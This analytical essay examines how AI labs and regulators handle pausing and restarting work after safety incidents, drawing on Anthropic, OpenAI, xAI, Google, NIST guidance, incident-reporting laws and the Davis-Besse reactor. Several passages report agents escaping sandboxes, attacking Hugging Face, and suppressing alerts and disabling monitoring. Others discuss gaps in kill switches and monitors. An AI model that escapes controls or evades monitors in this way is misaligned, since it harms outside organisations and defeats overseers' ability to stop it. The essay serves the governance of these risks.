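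thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepted that the company was right to admit it would not keep the old promise, but argued that it had still broken one that people relied on. He quoted Oliver Habryka, a critic who said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka also thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it.

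Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a dangerous model. But they had doubted that the company would ever pause under the old policy, and they came to prefer an honest statement of its limits. They also noted that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger a very expensive pause. A restart rule can create the same problem if staff learn that calling something an incident will stop their work for weeks.

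Under Anthropic's new policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether the risks are acceptable, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If they justify going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the trust must approve the risk report first. At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive's decision stands unless the board intervenes.

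thezvi wrote that he would admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Its pauses that summer do not clearly meet that standard, because they covered only some tests and training, and the company has published no estimate of what they cost. They also followed incidents, whereas the old promise was about models becoming too capable for their safeguards. Anthropic has shown that it will sometimes pause without being bound to, but not that it would hold back a leading model while a rival caught up.

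### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users publicly on his social network, X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and turned off Grok's text replies on X that day. The replies returned within days.

In an apology on 12 July, xAI blamed a software change, active for about 16 hours, that affected the instructions given to Grok. Old instructions had told Grok not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts it answered, so it copied extremist users. xAI said it had found the responsible lines by experiment, deleted them and tested the repaired system on simulations of the posts that had triggered the behaviour. This was a reasonable test for a narrow fault, and xAI described its test more clearly than many labs do.

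xAI had made a similar repair two months earlier, in May 2025, after Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised stricter reviews of such changes and round-the-clock monitoring, but those measures did not prevent the July episode.

xAI also launched a new model, Grok 4, on the evening of 9 July, while it was still dealing with the fallout. It later said the fault had nothing to do with the underlying model, which would make the launch defensible. But it published that explanation three days after the launch. If its staff had not established the cause by then, they were taking a considerable risk. xAI did not say when they knew, or who decided to go ahead.

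### Google and Meta

A company under commercial pressure can still take its time restoring a feature, as Google did in its best-known pause. In February 2024, it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after the chatbot had produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, hoped to restore the feature within weeks. Google began bringing it back about six months later, with a new image model and at first only for paying customers. The delay was embarrassing, but Google lost relatively little by waiting because the rest of Gemini kept working.

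Stopping the development of a leading model would cost far more. Semafor reported that by February 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Outsiders cannot tell from this opinion about competition what Google would do after a serious incident in its own tests.

In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg implied that the AI industry did not need a collective slowdown, citing Meta's decision to hold back a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. The delay may well have been a careful decision. But many AI models are late for ordinary reasons, so to judge this delay, outsiders would need to know what worried Meta's staff and what requirements the model had to meet before release.

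### How far the pattern holds

| Case | What stopped | Who decided | What allowed the restart | Commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber tests | Tests of unreleased models | Nobody named | New monitoring, better isolation and rules for outside testers | Releases depend on test results |
| Anthropic's training | Higher-risk environments | Nobody named | New monitoring, plus manual review for some | Competition with OpenAI |
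| Fable 5 | A whole model on sale | The US government | A new filter and the end of export controls | Lost sales of a new model |
| Grok | Text replies on X | Nobody named | Deleted instructions and a replay of the posts | The Grok 4 launch |
| Gemini | Images of people | Nobody named | Further work and a new image model | Rival image generators |
| Muse | A planned release | Nobody named | Unclear | Rivals' new models |

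OpenAI and Anthropic each restarted work before fully understanding an incident, though Anthropic took better precautions. At both companies, the early explanation was narrower than the later one. Companies also seem more patient when a stop disrupts less of their business. Google left one feature off for months, while xAI had its chatbot replying again within days. With so few cases, and such different faults, this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

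None of these accounts mentions a board demanding or resisting a restart. This is only weak evidence that directors were not involved in these decisions, because the companies wrote most of the accounts themselves and had little reason to describe internal arguments.

The labs' disclosures also depended on what they had looked for. Anthropic found its three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure led it to search, and it urged other labs to do the same. A lab that never searched would have nothing to report and would look safer than Anthropic. Anthropic disclosed its training pause only after most of that training had resumed.

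METR's planned review of the Anthropic incidents may answer some questions about Claude's behaviour, since Anthropic has offered METR all the transcripts and some access to the models. But the transcripts would not show who approved the restart or whether anyone at Anthropic had asked for more time.

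## Rules that protect the restart decision

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their rules after the incidents of summer 2026, and in October the US government published its own advice. Most of these rules make it easier to stop work, but they usually leave the restart decision to the lab's management.

### Stopping unless an alert is false

Under a rule OpenAI adopted in August, its safety, security and research teams get an urgent alert when monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

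OpenAI's rule treats an inconclusive alert as a reason to stop, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to carry on. By contrast, Thiokol's engineers lost the argument over *Challenger* because their data were inconclusive. The rule also reduces the personal risk to staff, because they don't have to demand a pause against a manager's wishes.

The rule is useless if no alert arrives. In early October OpenAI reported that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Even when the monitors work, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Agents could therefore have about an hour before anyone has to stop them.

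False alarms could weaken the rule more gradually. Suppose the monitors raise 20 urgent alerts a month, only one is real, and staff can disprove three-quarters of the false ones in time. They would pause needlessly about five times for each necessary pause. After a few months, people may start to accept weaker evidence that an alert is false. Reviewers at Anthropic have already dismissed correct warnings about the company's training tasks.

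The escape of 20 September is the only known case that could have tested the rule. The monitoring raised an alert, but the run continued for hours.

### Control Room

On 9 November OpenAI announced a central system, Control Room, that can cut any research job off from its model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Control Room gives each job an ID number when the job starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the software that runs the model, and the software checks that the job still has permission. If someone has ordered a stop, the software refuses the request. OpenAI says the last output comes at most 35 seconds after the order. If Control Room breaks down, all requests fail until it is working again.

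The design suits a lab where researchers constantly change their own code, because the stop does not depend on that code. Control Room should fix the fault that kept the run from stopping automatically on 20 September.

Staff were also unsure in September whether to stop the run, and a faster switch does not help until someone decides to use it. OpenAI has partly addressed this by letting a monitoring model order a stop without waiting for a person, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. This takes the initial decision to stop away from people with a launch deadline.

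Cutting off the model would not stop a program that an agent has left running on another company's server, or a copy of the model outside OpenAI's control. OpenAI says it continually checks for models running outside the system. But according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the company has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were false alarms.

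Raj mentions no special approval for restarting the same work. If none exists, a researcher could presumably request a new ID and carry on after a monitor stops their job.

### Conditions written in advance

A lab can limit pressure by writing its restart criteria before an incident, when nobody is waiting for a particular job. A useful criterion specifies the test, the passing result and who judges the result. OpenAI's conditions in September required it to run more attack tests but set no passing result.

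Some simple statistics show how demanding a criterion may need to be. If *n* independent attempts to escape all fail, the highest success rate *p* still consistent with that at 95 per cent confidence is given by

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Before the July restart, OpenAI's log recorded three failed attempts to reach outside addresses. With so few attempts, the chance that any one would succeed could be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing at the same confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 would succeed takes about 3,000 failures in a row. Even that could be too weak for a test like the one in July. If each of 1,200 agents had a one in 1,000 chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape would be about 70 per cent. The agents in July also shared what they learned, so their attempts were not independent and the real risk was probably higher.

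Written criteria fail when the person who wants the work done can waive them. Lawrence Mulloy of NASA, for instance, waived the shuttle's launch constraint for six flights in a row. A waiver should need the consent of someone who is not responsible for the schedule, and the directors should hear about it.

Anthropic apparently kept to such criteria after it reassigned product engineers in April 2026. That is the best sign that labs will keep to them, but it is only modest evidence of what a lab would do with a valuable model stopped after an attack, because this was a planned security effort with unpublished conditions.

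### Safety cases

OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Safety cases are structured arguments that other safety-critical industries have long used (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

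The requirement works against a fixed launch date, because someone has to make the argument before the work begins. It could also help with restarts. A good safety case lists its assumptions, so an incident that disproves one of them removes the basis for the approval. The September escape disproved OpenAI's assumption that the model could not reach the live internet, so the argument for running the job no longer held, however serious the escape was. A lab could make approval lapse automatically when this happens and keep the work paused until someone approves a new case.

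But the people who write a safety case often want it to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The RAF's recent safety case for the Nimrod had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the safety case as paperwork. A lab could guard against this by paying someone to look for flaws in its safety case, ideally someone who gains nothing from the run.

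There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Industries that use them also have inspectors, licences and long experience, so the effects are hard to separate.

### Assessors inside the labs

All these rules depend on a lab applying them to itself. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge described what OpenAI announced in August as "safety by press release", tbreak reported. She questioned whether safeguards that labs adopt by choice can be effective if no government checks them. Labs answer such doubts mainly with embedded evaluators, who could give directors and the public a source of information about a repair other than the managers who want to restart.

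In October Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR "employee-like access" to its offices, equipment, internal tools and systems. According to The Wall Street Journal, Anthropic's employees are supposed to share information with METR except in categories the company thinks are especially likely to leak, such as model architectures.

Sam Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would provide employee-like access too. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments are much narrower than an employee's view of the company:

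| Assessor | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether staff would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
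| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

thezvi, who set out these terms, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. That gap matters for restarts, because someone with that job could ask whether staff had obeyed the 30-minute rule or waived a criterion.

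The assessors also cannot read OpenAI staff's Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer worried about a hasty repair therefore cannot raise the concern with Apollo in confidence, and would probably remember the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

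OpenAI has secrets that outsiders could take to a rival, which is a good reason to control what information leaves the company. It is a weaker reason to choose which employees an assessor may question, because assessors can be required to keep designs secret and still hear complaints about deadlines.

OpenAI's terms for publishing outside evaluations have improved. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before METR (2026) could publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and Redwood then let OpenAI redact their summer review of its monitoring and could not independently disclose the redactions, according to Channel NewsAsia's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Under the November terms, OpenAI may not remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction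 affects its conclusions. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say that OpenAI refused.

That summer review is the best evidence that inside access works, because it found weaknesses that OpenAI then said it had fixed. But the published terms don't let assessors delay a restart. A four-month report would also come too late for a decision made in two days, so assessors could inform that decision only if they were already on site and could take their doubts straight to the board.

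### The federal guide

On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in AI training and testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the agencies call AI "super intelligence" (SI), as a recent executive order requires. An "SI control incident" is one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that get around the operator's limits.

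One of the ten practices, summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, is about restarting. The lab should rebuild from versions it has verified and check that its monitors, network restrictions and shutdown systems all work. It should then show that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agents did. It should also record the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

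OpenAI's restart on 7 July would not have met this standard, because the company describes no test of the repair and was not running its reasoning monitors. The agencies also advise looking for similar agents that may have been involved. That search might have led the responders to what another team had seen in May.

The guide also covers a problem specific to training. If a lab penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it breaking out, the model may learn to avoid the monitor rather than to stay inside its limits. The agencies therefore advise labs to design a recovery that neither rewards the original behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

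The guide's weakness is that it leaves the final decision to senior leaders, who are usually the people with revenue targets. Work should resume only if they are satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies recommend independent auditors for testing a lab's controls, but do not give them a vote on whether to restart. A written record of the remaining risk may still make an executive more careful, because a court or a director could read it later. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably. They could then also matter in judging whether directors met their duty of oversight.

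It is too early to know whether the guide has changed any restart. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the guide was written for labs and neglects the organisations their agents break into. According to the article, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. Mitiga has an interest in the subject, but the delay is a problem because people who do not know they have been attacked cannot object to a restart.

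### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union all require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. The deadlines differ:

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting | Protection for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Covers staff who work on severe risks; large developers need an anonymous channel |
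| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The state's general whistleblower law |
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | The EU's whistleblower directive, from August 2026 |

Reporting rules could counter the pressure to restart by making a lab explain itself to someone with no stake in its launch date. But a lab can restart before most reporting deadlines expire. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after finding the compromised service. Only two deadlines are that short. SB 53 gives labs 24 hours to report an imminent danger to people, and the EU code gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

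The definitions also leave gaps. Under SB 53, most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A lab must also report a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face would count. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European laws, applies its risk process to released models, but to internal models only in some cases. The research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release.

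SB 53's whistleblower section is stronger than its reporting rule in one respect. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also share anonymous internal reports with their directors at least quarterly, which gives the board a source besides executives' briefings. But a quarterly summary may arrive long after a restart. The act protects reports to managers, the attorney general and federal authorities, but not to an outside group such as METR. It also covers only fears of catastrophe or a breach of the act, so an engineer who merely thinks a sandbox needs another week of testing may not be protected.

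None of these laws lets an authority block the restart of a training run or an internal test. EU law comes closest, because the European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market. In the United States, the order that took Fable 5 off sale was based on export controls, which are not designed for safety incidents.

A judge could also gain some control over the restart decision. California's suit asks the court to order OpenAI to make its testing and development safe, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Depending on the order's wording, OpenAI might have to satisfy the court before resuming some kinds of work. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found. The state complains that the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information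 and redacted messages, The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports. If that is true, the attorney general, even with subpoena power, has had much the same trouble getting information from OpenAI as the company's directors once did.

### A reactor that needed permission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut down a reactor and require approval before it restarts. In 2001, the NRC gave in to production pressure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. After a near-disaster there, it kept the plant closed for two years.

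In early 2001 inspectors at another plant found dangerous cracks in the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. That August the NRC asked operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency accepted a compromise date of 16 February instead of issuing the order.

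In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of an American football through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held in the high-pressure cooling water. FirstEnergy later accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and agreed to pay $28 million.

The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the agency had decided to wait largely because it wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The report also said the NRC seemed to have informally begun requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed the report. If the inspector general was right, a public agency that sold no electricity had shifted the burden of proof in the same way NASA's managers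 had.

Once the damage was known, the NRC told FirstEnergy that the plant could not restart without its approval. The company bought an unused lid from a cancelled plant within months, but a special NRC panel's checklist for the restart also covered other safety equipment, the company's management and whether staff felt able to raise concerns. FirstEnergy had investigated the neglect of the leaks and concluded that a focus on production was to blame. The NRC approved the restart on 8 March 2004, on condition that outsiders assess the plant every year for five years. The shutdown cost FirstEnergy roughly $600 million.

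AI regulators could copy the checklist, which kept the operator from defining the problem as one damaged part. They could also copy the later outside assessments, because operators can easily neglect the promises they made to win approval once they have it.

Much else from the Davis-Besse case would be harder to transfer to an AI lab. The NRC could withhold permission because a reactor needs a licence, but no American law requires a licence to train or test an AI model. Engineers can measure the thickness of a steel lid and know how much is enough, but nobody has a comparable measure of a model's tendency to break out. A lab also runs thousands of jobs that change from week to week. Its rivals gain ground while it waits, whereas Davis-Besse's customers could get their electricity from other plants.

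The NRC had the same legal powers in November 2001 as in March 2002, but it used them firmly only after someone found a hole in the reactor. An AI regulator might also fail to use its powers firmly before a disaster, especially if it depended on the lab for information.

### Objections to outside approval

A two-year wait for outside approval would make most AI models obsolete, but approval can be much faster. The government cleared Fable 5 in less than three weeks. A law could require approval only after serious incidents and only for the work involved in them, and give the regulator a deadline. OpenAI has shown that a lab can bring jobs back one by one. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that failures involving agents may unfold faster than people can respond. That is a reason to automate the stop, but a person can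 still review the restart because there is time once the agents are off.

Finding enough experts is a harder problem. METR and a colleague from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A government office would have to compete with the labs for the same few people. It could manage with fewer if the lab had to produce the evidence and officials only checked it. But officials who could not tell a good test from a poor one would approve whatever they received, and the lab could then point to the approval if something went wrong.

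People may also report less if every report can stop their work for weeks. An engineer could call an escape a near-miss, or decide not to investigate closely. Aviation has reduced underreporting by separating reports from punishment. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and a prompt report usually protects them from a penalty for an unintentional violation. AI labs could give staff a similar channel for minor incidents and near-misses.

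That would not work for an attack on another company, where the rule is meant to keep the work stopped. The penalty for concealing such an attack has to be worse than the pause. Concealment is already risky, because outsiders sometimes find the evidence first. Hindustan Times reported that some of the break-ins labs disclosed in 2026 became public only after independent researchers had discovered them.

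The case for outside approval is therefore strongest for a small number of serious incidents that harm people outside the lab, where the lab's own losses are a poor guide to how long it should wait before restarting. Congress is considering a weaker proposal that would require developers to submit their most powerful models for independent security audits. The audits would give outsiders better evidence about a restart, but no power to delay it unless the auditors could also withhold approval.
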